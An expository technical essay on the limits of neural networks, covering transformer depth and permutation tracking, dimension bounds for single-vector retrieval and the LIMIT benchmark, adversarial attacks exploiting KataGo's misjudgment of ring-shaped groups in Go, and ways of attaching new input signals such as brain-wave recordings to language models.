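In a variant of the puzzle of the ball under one of five cups, each of the other four cups hides a different object. The cups stand in a row, and the list gives each swap as a pair of positions. The task is to find where all five objects end up.

The order of the swaps matters. If the objects start as A B C D E, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives B C A D E. The same two swaps in the opposite order give C A B D E. A model therefore can't find the answer just by counting how often each swap occurs. Counting would be enough for a light switch, which ends up in a different setting only if someone flips it an odd number of times.

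A person following the swaps one at a time would take n steps for n swaps. A group could do it faster by having one person merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while another merges swaps 3 and 4, and so on, then merging the results in pairs until one remains. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so each merger is a lookup in a fixed table. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, and doubling the list adds one more.

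A long enough list of cup swaps will need more rounds of computation than a transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform. The transformer could use fewer rounds by looking up the result of several swaps at once, but the tables soon become impossibly large. With five cups, there are ten different swaps, so a table of every possible series of 32 swaps would have 10³² entries.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

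Theorists study this trade-off using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output one bit. TC⁰ is the class of problems that wide, shallow circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and every gate except NOT can take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length n, for example as n² or n³, but the number of layers must stay the same. These circuits can count, sort, multiply and divide.

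One pass through a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of layers is fixed and the model stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision, where n is the input length. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with majority gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs, which replace each part of a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the combined circuit. The majority gates compute the averages a transformer needs when one position draws on many others.

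The method of merging swaps in pairs belongs to the class NC¹, in which each gate has at most two inputs but the depth may grow in proportion to log n. In the late 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. (A TC⁰ circuit can track four.) So if NC¹ contains any problem that TC⁰ does not, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can track five cups in a single pass for lists of every length.

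Theorists widely believe that TC⁰ is the smaller class, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still listed the question as open in September. A proof may be far off. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), researchers have no strong lower bounds even for three-layer threshold circuits, which are closely related to majority circuits.

Theorists have proved a limit for a weaker kind of transformer, which stores each number in a fixed number of bits however long the input gets. A single pass of such a model falls within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, so the model cannot even track whether a light is on after a long series of switch flips. Most theorists prefer to assume log n bits for an input of length n, because a model with a fixed number of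 bits cannot average evenly over a long enough input.

### Width, depth and written steps

A radio dish can only get wider, but a transformer can also get deeper or write more intermediate text. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out how fast width, depth and intermediate text each have to grow as inputs get longer. Their results cover any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do by reading one symbol at a time. Tracking the cups is one such task, with one state for each of the 120 orders.

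| What grows with the length of the list, n | How fast it has to grow |
|---|---|
| Width, with depth fixed | Faster than any polynomial in n |
| Depth | In proportion to log n is enough |
| Steps of chain of thought, with depth fixed | Faster than log n, and n steps are enough |

The lower limits on width and chain of thought assume that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. The result for depth does not require this assumption, because Merrill and Sabharwal describe a network that solves the task. The network can reuse its parameters by running the same block of eight layers more times for longer lists.

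If the layers don't have to be identical, a list of n swaps needs at most

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A network with 32 layers, as in some smaller language models, can then handle 64 swaps, and one with 80 layers can handle 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and about 440,000, but those figures leave out the rounding.) These are guarantees that a suitable setting of the parameters exists, and a cleverer construction might go further. They also show how little the impossibility result restricts a deep model in practice, since it applies only to lists of unlimited length.

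The same paper gives similar figures for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. A model with 32 layers is guaranteed to succeed on networks of 128 points, and one with 80 layers on networks of 2.1 billion. But the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space for a network of n points. That is about two million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the larger figure has no practical meaning.

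To find out what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of even permutations of five objects, meaning those that an even number of swaps can produce. There are 60 of them. For each size of model, they recorded the longest sequence that the best training run could follow with at least 95% accuracy. One series of models varied in depth and the other in width w, and these formulas fitted the results closely:

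layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7

Following a sequence twice as long took about five more layers, while doubling the width let a model follow only about seven more permutations. By these formulas, a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 follows about 23 permutations, and one with 24 layers follows about 313. A 6-layer model would need a width of roughly 700 trillion to match the 24-layer one. That figure is extrapolated very far from four widths between 128 and 1,024, but it gives an idea of how poorly width substitutes for depth.

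Adding depth is the most efficient way to solve the cups problem, but chain of thought solves a wider range of problems. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers that write out a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If another widely believed conjecture is true, depth that grows with log n is not enough to solve all of those problems.

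### Models without their chain of thought

He and colleagues tested how much a model can do without its written steps. They trained small transformers to multiply sequences of the same 60 permutations, writing down the running result after each one. The four-layer models were right every time on sequences of up to 128 permutations. The researchers then replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template. Accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Filler gives a model more positions to compute with, which amounts to extra width, but it does not add rounds of computation.

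Other models learned to answer without writing anything, although training gave them the correct running result at every position. Those with two layers could follow about 8 permutations, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. The longest sequences had 128 permutations, so the eight-layer models could not have scored much higher on this test.

All this agrees with the theory, but some of the other failures happened well within the theoretical limits. One group of models wrote down only every second result or fewer, so they had to combine several permutations at each step, and they did no better than guessing. Yet a small network can represent the fixed lookup table needed to combine a few permutations, and four-layer models had learned to follow about 30 permutations with no written steps.

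Another puzzle also has 60 states but combines even rearrangements of four objects with a dial that has five positions. A TC⁰ circuit can solve it perfectly, and a solution existed within the architecture, but training did not find it. Models without a chain of thought scored only 25% on sequences of 128, which is what they would get by working out the part that counting can settle and guessing the rest.

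The same problem affects much larger models. He and colleagues described the permutations to Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, as rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full chain of thought, the largest model found the final orientation after four rotations 62% of the time. Without it, no model scored above 3% for any number of rotations. But by Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 13 layers are enough to combine four permutations, and these models have many more, even allowing for the layers they need to read the definitions in the prompt. He and colleagues' theorems concern long inputs and do not predict failure at four rotations, although the paper presents the results as exactly what the theorems predict.

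Larger models solve more ordinary mathematics problems without written steps. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the researchers replaced four models' chains of thought with filler. The models then solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest did best. But accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points in all four, so the larger models did not depend noticeably less on their written steps.

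A system that can run code avoids the problem with the cups, since a short loop can apply the swaps one at a time.

### Searching with one vector

Many search engines try to match the meaning of a query as well as its words. A network converts each document in advance into a vector, a list of d numbers, which the engine stores. When a query arrives, a network converts it into a vector of the same length. The engine scores each document by its inner product with the query, multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results, and returns the k documents with the highest scores. This is fast enough for billions of documents, but a single inner product has to capture everything that makes a document relevant to the query.

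The network that produces the vectors can grow without making the vectors longer. According to *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026), earlier scaling laws for this kind of search all kept the vector length, d, fixed. The paper treats increasing d as a separate kind of growth.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how large d must be if every possible set of k documents, out of n, is to be the answer to some query. They gave all vectors a length of 1 and required a margin γ, meaning that every document in the set must outscore every document outside it by at least 2γ. They proved that

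C(n,k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof shows that the query vectors must be far apart and then counts how many of them can fit. Take two different sets, S and T, with query vectors u_S and u_T. Choose a document that is only in S, with vector v_i, and one that is only in T, with vector v_j. The margin requires

u_S · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 2γ

u_T · (v_j − v_i) ≥ 2γ

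and adding these gives

(u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ

An inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Since v_i and v_j each have length 1, their difference has length at most 2, so u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume is proportional to the radius raised to the power d. The C(n,k) small balls cannot have more total volume than the large one, so C(n,k) · γ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d, and dividing by γ^d gives the bound.

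With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical of real models, d must be at least as large as these values:

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 23 | 135 | (only one set) |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Search engines that cover the whole web mostly represent each document as a vector of fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the longest vectors in research have about 4,096. The required vector length grows slowly with the total number of documents but quickly with the number of documents each query must return.

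Whether anyone needs every possible set of documents is debatable. QUEST, a search benchmark, has 3,357 queries, but its 325,000 documents can form about 7 × 10⁹¹ sets of 20. Weller and colleagues argue in response that users can ask for almost any combination by joining conditions with "and" or "or". Their theorem does not identify which combinations a given engine will miss, and it does not cover engines that are allowed a few mistakes.

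### Four numbers per document

The bound depends heavily on the margin by which relevant documents must outscore irrelevant ones. If any positive margin will do, about 2k numbers per document are enough, however many documents there are. Weller and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, citing a 1985 result by Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl.

One way to see why is to place the documents along a moment curve. Give each document its own number t, and store the powers of t from t up to t^(2k). For k = 2, the vector is (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve the documents numbered a and b, use the polynomial

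p(t) = −(t − a)²(t − b)²

It equals zero at a and b and is negative everywhere else. Multiplying it out gives a constant plus multiples of the four powers of t. The coefficients of those powers form the query vector, and the constant can be dropped because it changes every score equally.

With five documents numbered 1 to 5, the query vector for documents 2 and 4 is (96, −52, 12, −1), which gives the five documents scores of 55, 64, 63, 64 and 55, in order. Documents 2 and 4 tie for first. The same method works for any other pair and for a trillion documents.

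But scaling all the vectors to length 1 makes the winning margins tiny. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, give a formula for the margin that a similar construction guarantees. For 1,000 documents and k = 2, this margin is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so a tiny rounding error could change the ranking.

They also found the best margin that vectors of any length can achieve. When n is much larger than k, it is about 1/(2√k), or 0.05 for k = 100. A margin of 0.1 is therefore impossible for k = 100 or k = 1,000, however long the vectors are. The table's values for those columns are valid lower bounds, but they are misleading because no vector length is enough. To reach the best possible margin, the length has to grow in proportion to k log(n/k). Bangachev and colleagues see this as good news because it helps explain how vectors of about 1,000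 numbers can serve collections of billions of documents.

Bangachev and colleagues also overturned what had looked like strong experimental evidence for a limit. Weller and colleagues had adjusted the query and document vectors directly, with no text or network involved, until every pair of documents was the answer to some query. They expected this to show the best that any model could do. Vectors of 4 numbers could handle 10 documents, vectors of 18 could handle 99, and vectors of 45 could handle 626. Extrapolating from these results suggested that even 4,096 numbers would fail beyond about 250 million documents. But the moment curve handles any number of documents with vectors of only four numbers. The limit in the experiment had come from the training objective. When Bangachev and colleagues repeated it with a different objective, the sigmoid loss, they needed close to the theoretical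 minimum of five numbers (the fifth fixes a common cut-off score), almost regardless of how many documents there were.

### The LIMIT benchmark

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each describing a person's likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them. A smaller version of the test uses only those 46 documents.

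The table shows the percentage of relevant documents each system found in its top 100 results on the full version and in its top two on the small version.

| System | What it stores for each document | Full version, top 100 | Small version, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | One vector of 4,096 numbers | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | One vector of 4,096 numbers | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | One vector of 3,072 numbers | 10.0 | 33.7 |
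| Qwen3 Embedding | One vector of 4,096 numbers | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | A short vector for every token | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | Which words occur and how often | 93.6 | 97.8 |

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, easily beat the neural networks. One can think of it as using a very long vector with an entry for every word in the vocabulary, most of them zero. But BM25 has its own blind spot for synonyms. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score on the small version fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3 Embedding's fell by 39%.

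Despite the benchmark's name, the mathematical limit may not fully explain these models' low scores. Longer vectors did help at first. Promptriever found 0.1% of the relevant documents when the researchers cut its vectors to 32 numbers, 12.8% with 1,024 and 18.1% with 2,048, but only 18.9% with all 4,096. In the experiment with freely adjusted vectors, 12 numbers had been enough for 46 documents. Weller and colleagues accept that the low scores on the small version of the benchmark point to other weaknesses in the models.

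Critics have made the same point more strongly. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) points out that the theorem does not imply that LIMIT's own set of queries and answers needs long vectors. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, cite two other critiques from 2026, which blame the size of the collection, where relevant documents are hard to pick out from irrelevant ones, and general failures of learning.

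Changing how the system compares a query with a document helped far more than lengthening the vectors. GTE-ModernColBERT finds the best match in the document for each token of the query and adds up the scores, so it can match "pizza" directly with "pizza". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, read all 46 documents and 1,000 queries of the small version and answered every query correctly in one response. Reading every document this way would be far too slow for a large collection, so search engines usually let a fast method select candidates and a slower model rank them. The slower model can't recover a document that the fast method didn't select.

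### What training fails to find

Wikum and colleagues measured the gap between what stored vectors allow and what trained models achieve. They took 20 search datasets, including LIMIT, and kept the document vectors fixed. For each query, they used the known answers to calculate a query vector that ranked the relevant documents as high as possible. On nearly every dataset, searches with these vectors found at least 95% of the relevant documents, even for DistilBERT, a small model whose vectors have 768 numbers. Searches with query vectors from trained networks rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%.

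This is good evidence that vector length was not the obstacle, but weaker evidence for the researchers' view that the obstacle lies in how the network processes queries. With 768 numbers per document and only two relevant documents, some query vector would pick out almost any pair, even if the document vectors were random. A high ceiling therefore doesn't show that the document vectors are arranged in a way a network could learn to use.

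After further training, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed to generalise to new queries. On LIMIT, it learned the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the relevant documents for new ones, although it had seen all of those documents as answers during training. GTE-ModernColBERT, after similar training, found 99.8%. On BRIGHT, whose queries are complex questions that often share few words with the right documents, the Qwen3 model went from 98% on the training queries to 25% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues caution that they used only one of many training methods and that better ones may exist.

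They also proved that a solution can be hard to learn even when a small network can represent it. In an artificial search task, each document has a short code of 0s and 1s. Each digit of the code that a query should retrieve depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from that digit's hidden list. A small network with one hidden layer can represent the perfect solution. It is hard to learn because changing a single word can change several digits, and averages over many queries are almost the same whatever the hidden lists are.

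A learner that sees only averages over examples would need a number of measurements that grows exponentially with vocabulary size to do noticeably better than guessing on this task. Ordinary training adjusts a network using averages over batches of examples, so under certain conditions it counts as such a learner. Unlike the limits for the cups, the proof does not depend on an unproved conjecture, though the researchers admit that the task is contrived.

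A different method, however, solves the problem easily. It gets simultaneous equations from individual examples, and for a vocabulary of P words, about 2P examples are enough to work out the hidden lists exactly, in time proportional to P³.

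## Go programs that misjudge one kind of position

The search task with hidden word lists was contrived, but the strongest programs for the board game Go seem to have a real weakness of the same type, in which a network could represent the right answer but ordinary training does not lead to it. These programs receive the position of every stone, so no information is lost through a sensor or an encoder.

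### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes it from the board.

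An eye is a small empty area enclosed by a group. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent can fill only one point at a time and a stone placed in either eye would have no liberties. When two opposing groups without two eyes enclose each other, the one with fewer liberties is usually captured first, so good players count liberties carefully.

A cyclic group is a group of stones connected in a ring. In the attack that made these groups famous, the attacker builds a small but sturdy group and lets the program surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, leaving the ring short of liberties. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website by the researchers who discovered the attack, the program passes up many chances to save the ring and still predicts a win long after its position is lost.

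### Beating KataGo

David Wu, a programmer and Go player, released KataGo in 2019, and it became the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are most plausible and how likely each player is to win. A search procedure then tries moves and replies, and applies the network to the positions they lead to. KataGo learns by playing against itself and training its network to predict the moves that the search rated highest. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

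In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. It started from random parameters and learned by nearly the same method as KataGo, but it always played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions. It could also run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The attacker first learned to make KataGo pass too early when KataGo played without search. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use, and the attacker won 99.9% of these games. The researchers stopped this by adding a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker, which learned to capture rings.

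KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when it used 4,096 visits per move, a setting that the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. It lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits and 72% of 50 games with ten million, which take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. About 2,400 times as much search lowered the loss rate by only about 25 percentage points. One likely reason is that the search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches, and the network misjudges rings there too.

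KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before losing the ring. This is the clearest example so far of the misplaced confidence that *Why the singularity won't be singular* predicted.

The attacker was not good at Go in general. Tony Wang, a researcher on the project and a novice player, beat it convincingly, as *Human games* recounts. But people could learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, another researcher and an experienced player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before play begins. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

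Other Go programs had the same weakness. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when it was using 100,000 visits per move, and other people used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but it was still predicting KataGo's replies. A player that loses to novices would normally win no games against such programs.

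### Counting round a ring

Wu gave the usual explanation in a discussion of the attack on the internet forum LessWrong. KataGo's network at the time was mainly convolutional. A convolutional layer combines the numbers at each point on the board with those of its immediate neighbours, so information moves only one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

He thinks the network learned to count liberties by passing running totals along a group. Each stone adds its own liberties to the total arriving from one side and hands the result on to the other side, and the same happens in the opposite direction. In a simplified version, if stone *i* has *lᵢ* liberties, its count after *k* layers is

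cᵢ = lᵢ + (lᵢ₋₁ + … + lᵢ₋ₖ) + (lᵢ₊₁ + … + lᵢ₊ₖ)

In an open chain, the sums stop at the two ends, and the count settles at the correct total. A ring has no ends, so the sums keep going round. Suppose a ring has 20 stones and five liberties, each touching only one of its stones. After 40 layers, the sums have gone round twice in each direction, so every stone has a count of at least 20, and a ring that is about to die looks very safe.

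Training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and says that one in a top professional game tends to make the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and the network handles them correctly. Elsewhere, under his username lightvector, he adds that even a large ring that the network miscounts often survives, so the mistake often has no effect on the game.

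Self-play may make this worse. If both players overestimate how safe a ring is, neither has much reason to attack it. The ring then survives to the end of the game, and the result seems to confirm that it was safe.

Some direct evidence supports Wu's account. When he edited positions that KataGo misjudged, opening the ring but leaving the group inside surrounded, KataGo consistently stopped misjudging them. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal numbers for two positions that differed only by the stone that closed the ring. The numbers stayed fairly similar up to layer 25, then a few channels diverged sharply at layer 26. Later training on rings changed those channels. Both findings tie the error to the closed loop, but neither shows that the network is counting liberties twice. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general picture.

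He had also tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years before the attack and found that they had serious trouble with cyclic groups. So at least one expert already knew of the weakness, and the new part was a program that steered games towards it.

### Three attempted repairs

Training KataGo on more examples of the rare pattern protected it against the original attacker, but not against one trained further. In December 2022 Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions with rings already on the board, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months KataGo's judgement of many such positions had changed dramatically. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired version. The new attacker won 47% of games when KataGo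 used 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. One was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained on a mix of games, 18% against the latest attacker and the rest ordinary self-play, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo.

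The last repair replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from across the whole board in a single layer. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that convolutional networks might struggle with rings too large for their local view, so the researchers expected a transformer to do better. Their 16-layer transformer played at roughly the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

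The researchers then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

| Program attacked | New attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
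| KataGo after nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All but the first of these attacks use rings. In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit. It plays as if it could capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so here too the information was available and the network did not use it properly. The researchers found that this attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

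Extra search gave uneven protection against the rings. Going from 512 to 4,096 visits defeated one of the attackers in the table almost completely, while others still won about half their games against 65,536 visits.

The arms race shows most clearly what the network failed to learn, because KataGo's defences against earlier attacks did not carry over to new kinds of ring. The new attacks varied the size of the ring, its location and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these differences subtle and the positions no harder to defend. KataGo had not forgotten its earlier defences, since by the end it could beat all eight of the earlier attackers. This counts against a suggestion from the LessWrong discussion that the attacker might keep moving between the four corners of the board forever, with KataGo forgetting one defence as it learned the next.

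The repairs did increase the computation needed for an attack. The ninth-round attacker needed 26% of the computation that had gone into its target, and the separately trained one needed less than 5%. Defending against any single, unchanging attack took little computation, so the researchers think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. The bottleneck is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence during the arms race.

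### Convolution or rarity

The transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolution alone is to blame. The transformer had learned only from games against itself, and it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. It also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. KataGo was never limited to a local view. Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo* (2026) that he had added a mechanism that combines information from the whole board within one layer. However, a summary of the whole board would not necessarily reveal which stones form a ring.

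The design may still matter somewhat. Tseng and colleagues cite a network that mixes convolution with a transformer. It handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but still got some wrong. The researchers leave open whether a much deeper transformer would succeed. Wu's account doesn't strictly depend on convolution, since a transformer could also learn to pass totals along a group. He wrote that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, but that was before anyone had tried one.

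Rarity explains more of the evidence. It fits the failure of both designs and KataGo's rapid improvement after training on more rings. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because KataGo kept losing to new rings after training on many examples. The current training run has produced more than 95 million games, according to KataGo's website, so even a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 games would have come up nearly a thousand times. People need far fewer examples. Wu told Go Magic that rings can fool human players at first too, but players usually pick up the idea quickly once someone explains it.

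Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the misjudgment, because a program explores little when its opponent is equally strong and plays the same way. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which has worked in other games, but they did not test it.

None of these experiments enlarged a network while keeping everything else the same, so they do not measure the effect of scale directly. KataGo's training history does offer a hint. The attacker that beat the 2022 network also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, so the remaining three quarters made KataGo stronger without removing the weakness.

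### KataGo since the repairs

In a Go Magic interview published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that from a research perspective the problem is "still unsolved". Fights between groups can vary in how many liberties the groups have, how many they share, how big their eyes are and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Each of these variations can combine with a ring, and Wu expects that some combinations will always be missing from the training data.

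KataGo has kept improving at ordinary play. Its developers released stronger networks in March and April 2026 and a new transformer-based design that summer. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the new design is significantly better at analysing games at about the same speed. There seems to be no published test of the new networks against attackers trained to beat them. The earlier transformer's results are a reason not to assume that the new design has solved the problem.

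In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presents this as a first. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes the deciding game as a calm contest for territory, with KataGo limited to 20 seconds a move. Shin needed the handicap to win by ordinary means. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten an earlier version while giving it nine stones, because he knew about rings.

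### What a strange failure says about ability

Go ratings express each player's strength as a single number. No set of ratings can describe these results, because the novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. Researchers knew that such loops could occur among weak programs, but Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that the loops should become rarer in games like Go as players improve.

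In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue more broadly against ranking minds on a single scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that measuring it with a single number requires arbitrary choices. Human abilities come in familiar combinations, so someone who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange", with abilities and failures that combine in ways people would not predict, even within one field.

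On this view, a mistake that any amateur would avoid does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding ability, and excellent results on one kind of task do not show that it is competent at another. KataGo fits this description well. It is superhuman in nearly all the positions that arise in normal games, but not in some positions with rings of stones. Because it plays only Go, it can't reveal much about general intelligence directly.

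One reply is that the failure hardly matters, because someone has to search for it. The public, including professional players, had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Finding it took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. A participant in the forum discussion with Wu also questioned how much credit such a win deserves, comparing it to querying a simulated copy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him. The participant thought it borderline whether the person doing this would really be the one beating Carlsen.

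Another participant expected such a search to find flaws in Carlsen's play, but only ones that a very strong player could exploit. That is a plausible guess, but nobody can copy Carlsen and test it. KataGo's flaw was so simple that a program that lost to novices could exploit it. Tseng and colleagues also compare programs with humans in one of their definitions of robustness, which requires that no opponent can lead a program into losing blunders that a human would not make. None of their repaired programs met this definition.

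The computation needed to find a winning attack also protects a program only until someone runs the search. Pelrine needed only the records of games the attacker had already won, with no access to the network. Outside games, rare situations can arise without an opponent. The risk from an automated trading system or a driverless car therefore depends on how often the situations it misjudges occur in the market or on the road, and how much harm each misjudgment does.

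The search is also relevant to the claim that a single system has blind spots it is "incapable of detecting internally". Many millions of games of self-play did not correct KataGo's weakness, but nearly the same training method found it once the researchers changed the goal from playing well to beating one fixed opponent. The attacker needed neither greater skill at Go than KataGo nor any information about the board that KataGo lacked.

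## Adding new kinds of input to a general model

KataGo received every stone on the board, so another sensor would not have helped it judge rings of stones. But when a sensor or encoder drops the signal, the obvious reply to the larger-receiver argument is to give the model another input. SpectralBridge did this on a small scale by giving an audio model a second stream of shifted sound.

Developers have been attaching new inputs to existing networks for years. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind trained an image encoder to feed a language model whose parameters they kept frozen. The same year Kevin Lu and colleagues taught a mostly frozen GPT-2 to classify images by retraining only small parts of it. Meta's ImageBind (2023) mapped images and five other kinds of input, including sound, depth and heat images, to comparable vectors by pairing each of the five with pictures. More recent systems handle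 signals that people rarely put into words, such as brain waves and starlight.

### How to attach a signal

*OpenTSLM* (2025) describes models that read medical recordings, built on small versions of the open language models Llama and Gemma. The software scales a recording to values between −1 and 1 and writes the original mean and spread into the prompt as text. It then cuts the recording into equal pieces, so 3,000 measurements in pieces of ten would give 300 pieces. Each piece xᵢ becomes a vector

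eᵢ = W xᵢ + posᵢ

where W is a grid of numbers learned in training and posᵢ marks the piece's place in the sequence. In one design, a small transformer then lets the pieces draw on each other, a further step converts each vector to the length the language model uses for its tokens, and the results go into the prompt between the words.

The other design condenses the recording to a fixed number of vectors and adds new layers inside the language model, which compute

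x′ = x + γ · softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here x is the model's internal state for the text, Q comes from the text, and K and V come from the recording. The softmax term weights the recording's vectors by how well they match the text, and d is the length of the vectors being matched. The learned number γ controls how strongly the result affects the model. If γ is zero, the recording has no effect and the language model works exactly as it did before.

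Both designs train the encoder. The first also trains a small set of extra parameters in the language model, while the second trains the new layers and leaves the language model frozen. In both, the model learns by predicting a written answer, so every recording needs accompanying text. OpenTSLM used explanations that GPT-4o wrote from a plot of each recording and the correct answer.

One task was to identify five stages of sleep from 30 seconds of brain waves. The best version, with one billion parameters, scored 69.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Language models that received the recordings as written numbers did far worse. GPT-4o scored 15.5 without any training on the task, and the best smaller model trained on it scored 9.1. The matching version with three billion parameters scored 54.4, so a larger language model did not help. Using a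 better encoder, Chronos-2, an existing model for forecasting time series, raised the score of a version with 270 million parameters from 51.4 to 68.3.

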